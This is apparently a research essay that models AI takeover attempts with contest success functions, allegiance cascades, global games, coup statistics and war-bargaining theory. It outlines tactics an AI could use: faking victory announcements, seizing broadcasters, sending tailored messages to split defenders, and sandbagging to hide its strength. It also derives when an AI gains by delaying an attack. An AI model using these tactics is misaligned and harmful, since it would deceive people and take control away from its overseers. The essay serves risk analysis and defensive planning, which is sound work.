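The AI has a 10% chance if w is 3.4, a 50% chance if w is 12.5 and a 90% chance if w is 85. The 10-90 range is 25, compared with 10 for the same contest without compounding. If the AI starts with one unit out of a thousand, its units must be far more effective, but the range is still about 22, so the probability still rises gradually in a larger world.

An early victory, or a small edge that makes one more likely, can be worth much more when gains compound. With w at 12.5, the AI's chance of taking everything rises from 50% to 86% if it wins the first battle and to 98% if it also wins the second. Without compounding, an AI with the same initial strength would have a 29% chance at the start and a 50% chance after one win.

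The timing of a defence matters for the same reason. If the defenders halve the AI's effectiveness before the first battle, its chance of taking everything falls from 50% to 26%. If they wait until it has three units, its chance falls from 98% to 88%.

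## Whether institutions switch to the apparent winner

A side can also become stronger without capturing anything if others join it because they expect it to win. Armies, companies and government departments consist of people who can obey, refuse or change sides. Few of them want to end up on the losing side, so their guesses about who will win affect the outcome. In an allegiance cascade, each party joins the apparent winner because others already have.

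Suppose an AI side has a strength of 1, its committed opponents also have 1, and undecided institutions have 8. If the undecided institutions all back the opponents, relative power is 1 to 9, and the AI side has a 10% chance of winning under the raffle rule. If they all join the AI side, relative power is 9 to 1 and its chance is 90%. A change in expectations can therefore move the AI side's chance between 10% and 90%, even if nobody has gained any weapons or computer chips. Either expectation would usually prove correct, because the institutions' choices help make it come true.

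### One changed threshold in a crowd of 100

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gives each person a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will. He imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and the riot spreads until all 100 have joined.

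He then replaces the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51.

The same method works for any group. If r is the share of people who have joined so far, the share in the next round is F(r), the proportion whose thresholds are no higher than r. The cascade stops when F(r) equals r. Granovetter applies this to crowds whose thresholds follow a normal distribution with an average of 25. No more than about six people riot if the standard deviation is below about 12.2, but nearly all do if it is just above that.

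Chance also affects who is present. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common, 37% of crowds contain nobody willing to start a riot. Another 14% contain one person who will start but nobody who will follow. About half of the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, even though everyone would riot in a crowd with exactly one person at each threshold.

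People also pay more attention to some neighbours than to others. Suppose 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting and someone has a threshold of 50%. If that person has 20 friends there, 15 of them rioting, and counts each friend twice, they see 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and join. However, in the simulations Granovetter reports of a crowd with friendships and evenly spread thresholds, the most common result is a single rioter, because many people no longer respond to the one person who would have set them off.

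A little unpredictability in each person can make these cascades less fragile. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) lets people join slightly before or after they reach their thresholds. When one other person is rioting, its formula gives a person with a threshold of 2 a 45% chance of joining, and a person with a threshold of 10 a 14% chance, at one of the noise levels used in the paper. So somebody will probably soon fill the gap that stopped the second crowd. The same randomness can start a riot in a crowd with no instigator, and its effects are stronger in larger groups. A large set of institutions might therefore have a more definite tipping point than the example of 100 people suggests.

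### Hidden preferences

Thresholds are hard to observe because people conceal what they want. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, describes citizens who weigh the rewards of supporting the stronger side against the discomfort of misrepresenting their own views. He calls this misrepresentation preference falsification. People who dislike a government may praise it in public for years, and by hiding their dislike they help persuade one another that opposition is hopeless.

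In one of his examples, a fifth of the population privately wants everything the opposition wants, but the government still has unanimous public support. If people come to believe that more than 15% support the opposition, the most discontented switch first, others follow, and the opposition ends up with everyone's support. If they believe the figure is below 15%, the opposition's support falls back to zero. These shares are weighted by influence, so a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region.

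Kuran uses this to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Early in 1917, Lenin told an audience that older men like himself would not live to see a revolution in Russia. Historians can find plenty of causes afterwards because a revolution reveals grievances that people had hidden.

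For AI takeover, this makes the denominator of the power ratio uncertain, because an institution that promises to resist an AI might give up as soon as others do, and one that cooperates might turn against the AI once resistance looks likely to succeed. Kuran suggests that new revolutionary governments repress even their former supporters partly because they remember how quickly the old government lost its supporters. An AI that gained power through a cascade could lose it the same way, unless it no longer needed human cooperation.

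### Why private information can produce a sharp cut-off

Kuran's examples often have two stable outcomes, and a small change in expectations determines which one occurs. Economists use global games to work out which one people will choose. In a global game, each player observes the true situation with a small private error and knows that the others do too.

*Global Games* (Morris and Shin 2000) begins with Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme's two-person example about investment, which also fits two generals deciding whether to revolt. Let w be the weakness of the government. A general who stays loyal gets 0. A general who revolts gets w if the other does too, and w − 1 if the other stays loyal. If both know w exactly and it lies between 0 and 1, there are two stable outcomes: both revolt, or both stay loyal.

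Now suppose each general has a slightly inaccurate estimate of w. A general whose estimate is below 0 stays loyal whatever the other does. If a general's estimate is just above 0, the other's is about as likely to be below 0 as above it. This general would run nearly a 50% risk of revolting alone, for almost no possible gain, and so stays loyal too. Knowing that, a general with a slightly higher estimate also stays loyal.

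In an illustrative calculation with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate below which neither general revolts rises from 0 to 0.15, then to 0.25, then to 0.31, and eventually approaches 0.5. By the same reasoning, the estimate above which a general revolts whatever the other does starts at 1 and falls towards 0.5. Each general therefore revolts only if their estimate is above 0.5. This is true however small the errors are, provided there are some.

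*Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) studies the same problem with a large population. The regime's strength, s, is the share of officials who must defect to bring it down. A defector loses c whether or not the regime falls, and gains 1 if it does, so an official defects if the regime's chance of falling is at least c. When everyone knows s exactly and it lies between 0 and 1, the regime falls if all the officials expect it to fall and survives if they all expect it to survive.

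With small private errors, officials settle on a single cut-off. Morris and Shin show that an official whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off should consider every possible share of defectors equally likely. If s* is the strength at which the regime only just falls, the chance that at least that share defects is 1 − s*. The official is undecided when this chance equals c, which gives

s* = 1 − c

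The table shows illustrative calculations with c at 0.5. Each official's error has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the officials have no other information about the regime's strength.

| Share of officials who must defect (s) | Share who defect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 98% | Regime falls |
| 45% | 84% | Regime falls |
| 49% | 58% | Regime falls |
| 51% | 42% | Regime survives |
| 55% | 16% | Regime survives |
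| 60% | 2% | Regime survives |

The regime's fate changes abruptly at 50%, even though every official has imperfect information. Their errors average out because there are many officials, much as luck averages out over many losses in a Lanchester model. If only a few generals mattered, the change would be less abrupt.

In an AI takeover, human institutions would be the regime, and a stronger AI would need fewer defections. Suppose the undecided institutions from the first example switch sides once the AI's own strength passes that of its committed opponents. The AI side has about a 10% chance of winning when the AI's strength is 0.95 and about a 90% chance when it is 1.05. This increase of about a tenth would raise the chance of winning as much as an 81-fold increase would in a raffle where nobody changes sides.

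### Public information can bring back several outcomes

The single cut-off appears only if private information is accurate enough compared with public information. Under Angeletos and colleagues' condition, if the shared estimate of the regime's strength has a standard deviation of 0.2, private errors must have a standard deviation of at most 0.1. If the shared estimate's standard deviation falls to 0.1, that limit falls to 0.025. Better public information can therefore make the outcome harder to predict from strength alone.

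Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, discuss criticisms of their approach. One is that prices and other public information can help people coordinate, which again makes several outcomes possible. Another is that it is unclear what the noisy signals in these models correspond to in real life.

When several outcomes are possible, the curve of success against strength could be flat instead of steep. Suppose officials defect or stay loyal because of a rumour that has nothing to do with the regime's strength. A regime that falls if 20% of officials defect might then be as likely to fall as one that falls only if 80% do. Each attempt would still end with nearly everyone on one side.

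A public announcement can have a large effect even if it contains little new information. Morris and Shin give the example of financial markets reacting strongly when central bankers state the obvious. Each trader knows that the others have heard the announcement too, and cares how they will respond.

In the model by Angeletos and colleagues, people who see a regime survive an attack learn that it is not among the weakest, and nobody attacks again until enough new private information arrives. Even then, another attack is possible but not certain. The regime's strength may predict whether it eventually falls, but not when or after how many attacks. A long quiet period might therefore be weak evidence about whether institutions would hold together in a crisis.

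### Coups and the appearance of success

Military coups are probably the closest real example, because officers must choose a side within hours. According to a review on War on the Rocks, a defence website, Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* treats coups as games of uncertainty. The book rejects the idea that they resemble battles or violent elections. Officers can rarely tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*.

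Plotters can take advantage of this uncertainty. A review in Australian Outlook describes how they try to convince senior officers that most of the army has already joined them, which Singh calls "making a fact". If enough officers believe the claim, it becomes true. The review also reports a strong correlation between plotters' rank and their success. This correlation can't isolate the effect of expectations, because senior plotters command more troops and officers may also find their claims of support more believable.

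Broadcasters matter because they reach everyone at once. On WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh says that plotters must make a coup appear inevitable by seizing the major television and radio stations and shutting down any they don't use. He considers Turkey's failed coup a textbook example of failing to do this. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces part of his argument to Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, information that everyone has, everyone knows that everyone has, and so on. An officer who hears a victory announcement on national radio knows that the other officers are hearing it too.

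Singh's account differs from the global games with a single cut-off, where people act on private estimates of strength. A successful broadcast gives everyone the same reason to switch, and a fairly weak group of plotters might win if it controlled the broadcast. The account is therefore better evidence for a steep response to apparent strength than to actual strength.

### What coup success rates can show

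*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 coup attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. It defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the chief executive. It leaves out plots and rumours, which governments sometimes invent to justify repression. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the 1991 Soviet coup, which removed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days, counts as a failure.

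More recent figures are almost the same. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (Qi, 2024) reports 491 attempts since 1950 in an updated version of the data, of which 245 (49.9%) succeeded. Africa in Fact's *Why coups persist in Africa* reports 220 attempts in Africa, of which 109 succeeded. The totals may soon change, because Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger in August 2026 and announced substantial revisions.

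Some recent periods have higher success rates. Twelve of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded, and Noon Post, a news site, counts at least ten successes and seven failures in Africa since 2020. These samples are small, and with 12 successes in 18 attempts, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 87%.

In *When Coups Win*, Capozza (2026) argues that plotters act as soon as their prospects justify the risk, so the success rate of attempted coups reflects what plotters stand to gain and lose. A rate near one half therefore doesn't mean that half of all possible coups would succeed, and it can stay there while attempts become much rarer. For example, if plotters slowly gain strength and always act once their chance reaches 50%, half of their coups will succeed whether the decisiveness of the contest is 1 or 10.

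The same problem would affect a record of AI takeover attempts if the AIs chose when to act. The coup data show that plotters often fail, so there is probably no exact threshold of power, known to everyone in advance, at which failure turns into success. But plotters could fail because of bad luck during the coup or because they misjudged who would join it, and these two explanations have different implications for how steeply the probability of success rises with power.

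Capozza also finds that success rates are highest for the actors with the least firepower. In his model, the outcome depends on people with weapons, command or access to the leader, and adding ordinary supporters makes no difference. This is another reason to doubt that the number of an AI's copies or robots would predict its chance of taking over a state.

### Whether an AI could appear to be winning

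These models and cases concern people, so applying them to AI is an inference. An AI attempting a takeover could copy coup plotters by seizing broadcasters or faking announcements from generals that they had joined it. It could also fake orders and conversations, which might persuade each unit that the units around it had already surrendered.

However, an AI might not need anyone to join it. It could aim only to prevent its opponents from acting together, and private messages might do that better than a broadcast. Li, Song and Zhao (2021), in *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation*, study how a regime can use information to deter an attack. Under the best policy, the regime tells some people its true strength and others a slightly higher figure. This always works better than telling everyone the same thing. An AI that already controlled important systems could be in the regime's position,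 and sending thousands of slightly different messages would take it very little effort.

There are good reasons to doubt that this would work. Officials who know that an AI can imitate voices and video might ignore any message they can't confirm in person or over a secure line. A false claim of victory is also less convincing if a loyal commander can reach the troops and contradict it. The persuasion experiments don't show whether it would work, because they did not test beliefs about who was winning a conflict.

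But distrust would also harm the defenders. If officers ignored every electronic message, genuine orders to resist might fail along with fake ones. Institutions could therefore need secure ways to confirm that others are still resisting as much as they need weapons.

Human allies would make the appearance of success more believable. A general or minister could give orders through the usual channels, and many of the people who obeyed might not know that an AI had planned the attempt. The link between rank and coup success suggests that a few senior allies could help an AI more than many ordinary supporters.

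### Whether other AIs would switch sides

A cascade among AI systems could produce the coordination advantage that Carlsmith describes, even without a prior agreement. Whether it would happen depends partly on how much their thresholds vary. Copies of one model would probably have similar thresholds. In Granovetter's normal distributions, when a group has an average threshold of 25% and little variation, hardly any members act without an outside push. But if something raised participation well past 25%, nearly all of the copies could follow at once. A mixture of models from different developers might include more systems willing to act early, which could make a cascade easier to start.

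Developers might not foresee such a cascade. If AIs hid a desire for power, as the citizens in Kuran's account hide their discontent, one AI's visible success could change what the others expected and lead them to reveal it.

There are also reasons to expect no cascade among AIs. An officer joins the winning side to avoid prison or death, and perhaps to gain a promotion. An AI might not care about being switched off, or might care more about following its developers' instructions. It might also expect a victorious rival to delete it, retrain it or take its computing power. AIs with incompatible aims would then have no more reason to trust the apparent winner than humans would.

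### Whether institutions would join a non-human claimant

The coup record provides little evidence about outsiders, because Powell and Thyne count only attempts led by people within the state and exclude takeovers in which foreign forces are the main actors. The officers who join a coup know roughly how they will live under the new government, because its leaders are usually people like them. Officials deciding whether to support an AI would know much less about what they would get in return.

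Fear alone may not win supporters. In Capozza's model, losers face purges, so undecided officers hurry to join the likely winner. A reputation for savagery helps the plotters until they become so frightening that nobody gains by joining them. An AI that seemed likely to disempower everyone, including its helpers, would have this problem in an extreme form.

The global game gives a rough idea of the effect. If supporting the AI costs half as much as a supporter would gain from its victory (c = 0.5), institutions give way if fewer than 50% of officials need to defect. If the gain falls until the cost is 90% of it (c = 0.9), they give way only if fewer than 10% need to defect. If the cost is greater than the gain, nobody joins. The threshold is equally sharp whenever the gain exceeds the cost, but an AI whose victory would benefit supporters less has to be much stronger to reach it.

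Strong convictions would slow a cascade too. Kuran notes that some of the Shah's supporters stayed loyal at great personal risk after his fall, and his model implies that those who most preferred the old order would hold out longest. Many people would probably feel more strongly about being ruled by an AI than about a change of president. The threat might also lead institutions to form a coalition against the AI, as in the models of conquest, instead of rushing to join it.

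Institutions could still help an AI without accepting it as a ruler, as Cortés's local allies joined him against a common enemy. A government might accept an AI's help against a rival, or a company might obey a human leader whom an AI had helped into power. These institutions would be choosing between human sides, so their objections to AI rule might not affect their choice until the AI no longer needed their help.

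## Whether uncertainty about relative power smooths a sharp threshold

Before a takeover attempt, nobody would know exactly how strong each side was or which institutions would change sides once it began. Because of this uncertainty, the forecast probability of success rises gradually with the AI's estimated relative power, even if the true probability jumps from zero to one at a threshold.

### How a step becomes a slope

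Suppose the AI side always wins if it is stronger than its opponents and always loses if it is weaker. A forecaster estimates that it is 1.5 times as strong, but about a third of such estimates are wrong by more than a factor of two. If the errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the AI side's chance of winning is

P = Φ(ln R / ln s)

Here R is the estimated power ratio, s is the typical error, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When R is 1.5 and s is 2, ln R / ln s is 0.58, so the chance is Φ(0.58), or 72%. The table gives illustrative calculations for other values of s.

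| Typical error in the estimate | Chance at an estimated ratio of 0.5 | Chance at an estimated ratio of 1.5 | 10-90 range of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.1 | Almost 0% | Over 99.9% | 1.3 |
| Factor of 1.5 | 4% | 84% | 2.8 |
| Factor of 2 | 16% | 72% | 5.9 |
| Factor of 3 | 26% | 64% | 17 |
| Factor of 10 | 38% | 57% | 366 |

Uncertainty about where the threshold lies has the same effect. If the forecaster could also be wrong by a factor of two about the ratio needed for victory, the 72% falls to 66%.

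Uncertainty about relative power makes the forecast gradual, but the true chance of takeover still jumps from zero to one at the threshold. If relative power doubled every year and the typical error in estimating it stayed at a factor of two, the forecast would take about two and a half years to climb from 10% to 90%. Nobody would know when the threshold had been crossed.

### Adding inherent chance

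Real conflicts also involve inherent chance, which would vary if the same forces fought again. If luck and the forecaster's errors are independent, and both are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, their variances add:

total spread = √(spread from luck² + spread from ignorance²)

Randomness in the contest and error in estimating relative power both smooth the forecast, and the larger of the two matters most. If the stronger side almost always wins but estimates of relative power are typically off by a factor of two, relative power must rise by a factor of 5.9 to move the forecast chance of winning from 10% to 90%. With Hwang's estimate for the Second World War, the same error increases this factor from 3.6 to about 9. In a raffle, where each side's chance of winning is proportional to its power, the error increases it only from 81 to about 120.

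A forecast with a range of 9 could also come from a contest with a decisiveness of 2 and perfectly known forces, or from an exact step and a typical error of a factor of 2.4. All of these give almost the same forecast for a single attempt.

### Five attempts at 20%

The difference appears when there are several attempts. Suppose five equally strong AIs try to take over one after another, nothing else changes, and a forecaster gives the first a 20% chance of succeeding.

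If the 20% is inherent chance, each attempt is a new draw. The chance that all five fail is 0.8^5, or 33%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. If the 20% is ignorance about one fixed threshold, the five AIs are either all above it or all below it, and the chance that any succeeds is still 20%.

The middle row of the table shows a mixture of two equally likely cases. In one, every attempt is certain to fail, and in the other, each attempt has a 40% chance of success.

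| Source of the 20% | Chance of the second attempt, after one failure | Chance of the fifth, after four failures | Chance that at least one of five succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent chance | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Half hopeless, half 40% each time | 15% | 5% | 46% |
| One unknown threshold | 0% | 0% | 20% |

If luck alone decides whether a takeover attempt succeeds, people learn nothing from a failed attempt about the odds of the next one. If a fixed threshold of relative power decides it, a failure proves that an equally strong AI would also fail, but this becomes less reassuring quickly as AI improves. For example, if estimates of relative power are typically off by a factor of two, an AI with an estimated ratio of 0.56 has a 20% chance of success. After it fails, an AI that is 10% stronger has a 5% chance, compared with 24% if there had been no earlier attempt. An AI twice as strong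 has a 45% chance, compared with 56%.

Better measurement can also help only where the uncertainty comes from not knowing relative power. A perfect test of relative power before any attempt would change the 20% in the bottom row to either 0% or 100%, but would leave the 20% in the top row unchanged.

### Whose uncertainty counts

The AI decides whether to attempt a takeover using its own estimate of relative power, while the defenders use theirs to decide how to prepare. Suppose the AI will try only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 60%. If the contest is a step, so that the stronger side always wins, and the AI's estimate is typically off by a factor of two, it will wait until it estimates that it is about 1.19 times as strong as the defenders.

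The AI will sometimes underestimate its relative power and wait even though it could win. When the true ratio is just above 1, it attempts a takeover 40% of the time. Its uncertainty therefore smooths only part of the step, because the risk of takeover still jumps from zero to 40% at equal strength. The risk then rises gradually to 77% at a ratio of 2 and 96% at a ratio of 4.

The defenders' uncertainty can lead them to prepare too little or too late, though it doesn't itself change who would win. If they estimate that the AI side is half as strong as they are, with the same typical error, there is a 16% chance that it could already win. If the AI makes its own estimate with an independent error of the same size, the two estimates will differ by more than a factor of 2.7 about a third of the time.

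### How well AI systems predict their own success

Current AI systems are mostly overconfident. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open mathematics problems from geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. Of the problems it chose, 87 were clearly stated and still open. On average, it forecast a 62% chance of solving each of these, but it solved only nine (10%). It ranked the problems better, giving a solved problem a higher forecast than an unsolved one about 71% of the time.

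Letting the model choose the problems probably widened the gap, because anyone who picks the most promising of many options tends to pick ones they have overrated. An AI choosing the best of many takeover plans would also tend to overrate the plan it picked.

The steeper the slope, the less an AI has to misjudge its strength to be this overconfident. A forecast of 62% when the truth is 10% overstates the odds by a factor of about 14. Under the raffle rule, an AI would have to overestimate its relative power by the same factor to make this mistake. With a decisiveness of 3.42, a factor of 2.2 would be enough, and with a decisiveness of 10, a factor of 1.3.

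Other studies find similar gaps in computing tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review proposed solutions to 100 software problems. Depending on the model, the agents predicted success 61% to 77% of the time, but the true rates were 22% to 35%. Asking other AIs might not help much. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before work began on whether a solution would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

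The overconfidence persists after work begins. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that halfway through long tasks, average confidence was 77%, while the actual success rate was 31%. Stronger models may be less overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), the least overconfident model overestimated its success by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the most overconfident, a much smaller model, by 38 to 41.

AI systems aren't always optimistic, however. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) found in *AgentTime* that agents usually overestimate how long a task will take them, whereas people tend to underestimate it.

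In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether such estimates affect decisions. They offered models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that each model could complete half of them. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high. Some models, including several versions of Claude Sonnet, accepted fewer contracts after failing at earlier ones, and their profits rose.

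This is evidence that an AI's estimate of its chances would affect whether it attempted a takeover, and an overconfident AI might attack prematurely. But developers may remove much of this overconfidence for ordinary commercial reasons. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) found in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* that reinforcement learning can teach models to recognise which problems they can solve, and that the skill carries over to new kinds of problem.

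*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) found that an agent given this kind of training learned which tasks it was likely to fail, but found little sign that it learned which attempts at the same task would fail. This resembles the difference between not knowing a fixed threshold and inherent chance, because an agent can learn how hard a task is but may be unable to predict its luck on a particular attempt.

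The defenders might be overconfident too. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which both people and language models overestimated how well they would do at tasks such as answering trivia questions and predicting football results.

### Why uncertainty can cause a war that neither side wants

War is costly, so two sides that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two sides dividing $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each side $20 and gives each a 50% chance of taking everything. War is then worth $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if each side is certain it would win, neither will accept less than $80, so no split can satisfy both.

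In widely used textbooks, this view of war as failed bargaining has displaced the older view that states simply seek victory, according to Lake and Wan's *Paradigm Shift* (2025).

The slope of the contest affects how much the two sides must disagree about their relative strength before they can't settle. Suppose the AI side and its opponents each believe they are 1.5 times as strong as the other, and each thinks its estimate is typically off by a factor of two. If the contest is a step, so that the stronger side always wins, each side gives itself a 72% chance of winning and demands at least $52, so they cannot agree. Under the raffle rule, each gives itself about a 59% chance and demands at least $39, which leaves $22 to bargain over.

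Fearon points out that rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate, so lasting disagreement must come from private information, such as secret plans or weapons, unless emotion or the difficulty of the problem causes one side to misjudge. Sharing the information would let them find a settlement, but each side has reasons not to be honest. It might exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or hide it to keep the advantage of a surprise attack.

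His example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies because it had better intelligence and had recently reformed its own forces. But Russia would have had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of those forces.

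An AI might conceal its strength by deliberately doing badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Barkan and colleagues note that an AI must know which questions it can answer to aim for a particular score. An overconfident AI would score lower than it intended, perhaps low enough for people to notice. Better self-assessment would therefore help an AI hide its strength as well as judge when to attack.

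*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions for war, such as private information, are necessary but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads. If that is right, chance affects whether a conflict with AI begins as well as who wins it.

### Goldstein's case that AI and humanity would disagree

*Will AI and humanity go to war?* applies Fearon's account to AI systems that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with people's. Goldstein expects both sides to find it unusually hard to estimate who would win. Researchers usually measure AI with benchmarks, but no formula converts benchmark scores into a chance of winning a war. Developers also understand little about how their systems reach decisions, and the systems can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations.

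A war between AI and humanity would have no precedent to serve as a guide. The two sides might fight over information and computer networks instead of territory, using methods with almost no track record. Biological and chemical weapons might not affect an AI, and the AI would make decisions much faster than people.

Goldstein accepts that a war could be equally hard for both sides to predict, in which case they might still agree on the odds. But he gives further reasons to expect disagreement. AIs and humans might analyse the same evidence differently, and people who think of AI as a docile tool might assume they couldn't lose. Bluffing could also work better than usual because each side would know so little about the other.

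People can test an AI repeatedly before a conflict, and in some respects they know more about it than they would about a foreign army, because they built it. But testing is less useful if the AI hides its abilities, and it reveals little about how well millions of people would resist. Goldstein recommends tests of the abilities that matter in war, research into how AI systems reason, and war games.

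Accurate information would not remove every danger. Goldstein argues that people might attack AI early if they expected it to become much stronger, because they couldn't trust it to keep a bargain later. He defines power as the chance of victory and thinks sudden shifts in power are among the most dangerous. If the contest success function is steep, the chance of victory could shift suddenly even if AI improved smoothly.

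### Whether AI and humanity can bargain at all

Bargaining models treat each side as a single party, but AI and humanity may each be several. Companies and states might make separate deals with different AIs, and perhaps no AI could make promises for the others. Goldstein replies that AIs could organise themselves, for example by voting online and pooling money in digital currencies. He adds that they could fight something like a civil war without a government.

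The two sides might also never negotiate. An AI might pursue its goal without considering offers, or people might never learn that it wanted anything. The model applies poorly to a covert takeover because defenders can't offer terms to an opponent they haven't noticed.

A further objection is that the period in which bargaining matters could be very short. Goldstein limits his argument to a wide middle range of AI capabilities, since a party has little reason to negotiate with one far weaker than itself. The width of that range depends partly on how steeply the probability of winning rises with relative power. If it rises steeply, a small gain in relative power could take the AI side through the whole range, so the two sides might have little time to reach an agreement.

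### When peace can be bought

Uncertainty can cause war even if both sides have the same information. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (Taylor 2024) models a government that offers rebels a share of a country's resources. A random shock then makes the rebels stronger or weaker, both sides see the result, and either can reject the split and fight. War destroys some of the resources and the winner takes the rest. War can break out because the sides fix the split before the shock and can't renegotiate it afterwards.

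Taylor calls this a ratio-form contest, although the odds depend on the difference between the two sides' arms. The logarithmic transformation that Jia and colleagues describe turns the contest into the raffle rule with a shock that multiplies the rebels' strength.

To guarantee peace, the government must find a split that neither side would reject after any possible shock. Suppose the two sides are equal and the shock can multiply or divide the rebels' strength by up to s. At best, each side would have a chance of s/(1 + s) of winning a fraction α of the resources, the part that survives a war. A split can satisfy both only if 2α × s/(1 + s) is no more than 1, which gives

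s ≤ 1/(2α − 1)

If war destroys 20% of the resources, peace is guaranteed only if the shock changes the rebels' strength by no more than a factor of 1.67. If it destroys 40%, the limit is 5, and if it destroys half or more, there is no limit. The limit is lower in steeper contests. When war destroys 20%, it falls from 1.67 to 1.16 with a decisiveness of 3.42, and to 1.05 with a decisiveness of 10.

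Taylor also finds that the government won't always choose guaranteed peace when it is available. When uncertainty is low, the government offers the rebels enough to guarantee peace, and the amount needed rises as uncertainty grows. Once uncertainty passes a certain point, the government offers less and accepts some risk of war.

The next table applies Taylor's equations to an invented case, with people as the government and an AI side as the rebels. People start ten times as strong, war destroys 20% of the resources, and shocks of every size are equally likely on a logarithmic scale.

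| Largest change in the AI side's strength | Share people offer the AI side | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 0% |
| Factor of 1.5 | 10% | 0% |
| Factor of 2.2 | 14% | 0% |
| Factor of 3 | 13% | 18% |
| Factor of 3.8 | 12% | 28% |

People stop guaranteeing peace at a factor of about 2.3, although they could guarantee it up to about 3.8. Better monitoring would lower the chance of war only in the last two rows, because that chance is already zero in the first three.

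The model is probably too pessimistic when the two sides can renegotiate, and too optimistic when they can hide the shock's effects. It also assumes that the AI side would be content with a share, which an AI that wanted total control might not be. Still, in the model, the AI side's share doubles from 7% to 14% as its strength becomes less predictable, even though there is no war and its average log strength doesn't increase. An AI could therefore benefit from being hard to measure even if it never intended to fight.

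## Whether a gradual curve would produce failed AI attempts as warnings

If the odds of takeover rise gradually, AI systems will pass through a stage where they have, say, a 20% chance of winning. An optimist might infer that some AI will try to take over at that stage, probably fail, and alert people while they can still respond. People who study AI risk call a visible AI attack or power grab a "warning shot" if it fails or stays limited and alerts people to the danger.

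A gradual contest success function doesn't by itself imply that failed AI attempts would serve as warnings, because it gives the chance that an attempt succeeds, not when an AI would make one. An AI with a 20% chance of success today might have an 80% chance in a few years, so it would attack now only if it had a reason not to wait.

### When waiting stops paying

The timing rule below is an illustrative derivation, not a published result. Suppose an AI's relative power grows at rate g and the contest follows the ratio form with decisiveness m. People discover or replace the AI at rate h, after which it can no longer attempt a takeover. The AI values a successful takeover at 1 and everything else at 0.

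If p is its current chance of success, the ratio form implies that p rises by m·g·p·(1 − p) per year. Waiting also puts the whole opportunity at risk, which costs the AI h·p per year. It therefore gains from waiting as long as

m·g·p·(1 − p) > h·p

Dividing both sides by p and rearranging shows that waiting stops paying when the chance of success reaches

p = 1 − h/(m·g)

If relative power doubles every year, g is 0.69. If h is 0.5, the AI has a 39% chance of losing its opportunity within a year. The table uses these values for AIs that start with a tenth of their opponents' strength.

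| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of success at the time of the attempt | AIs that never get to try | AIs that try and fail | AIs that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 62% | 27% | 11% |
| 3 | 76% | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 93% | 84% | 1% | 15% |

So in this simple model, a gradual curve does produce failed attempts that could serve as warnings. Under the raffle rule, 72% of attempts fail, compared with 24% when m is 3 and 7% when m is 10. If m is 0.70, Hwang's estimate for seventeenth-century battles, the AI gains nothing by waiting and attacks at once, however weak it is. If m is 3.42, his estimate for the Second World War, it waits until it has a 79% chance of winning.

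However, m and g appear in the rule only as a product, so fast growth has the same effect as a steep curve. If relative power doubled every three months, an AI would wait for an 82% chance of success even under the raffle rule. If it doubled only every three years, an AI facing an m of 3 would attack with a 28% chance of success. Expecting warning shots therefore requires assuming that the odds rise slowly over time as well as gradually with power.

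Defenders can make AIs attempt takeover earlier by replacing or inspecting them more often. If h doubles to 1 and m is 3, an AI attacks when its chance of success is 52% instead of 76%. A larger share of attempts then fails, but fewer AIs survive long enough to make one.

### The cost of failure and the value of peace

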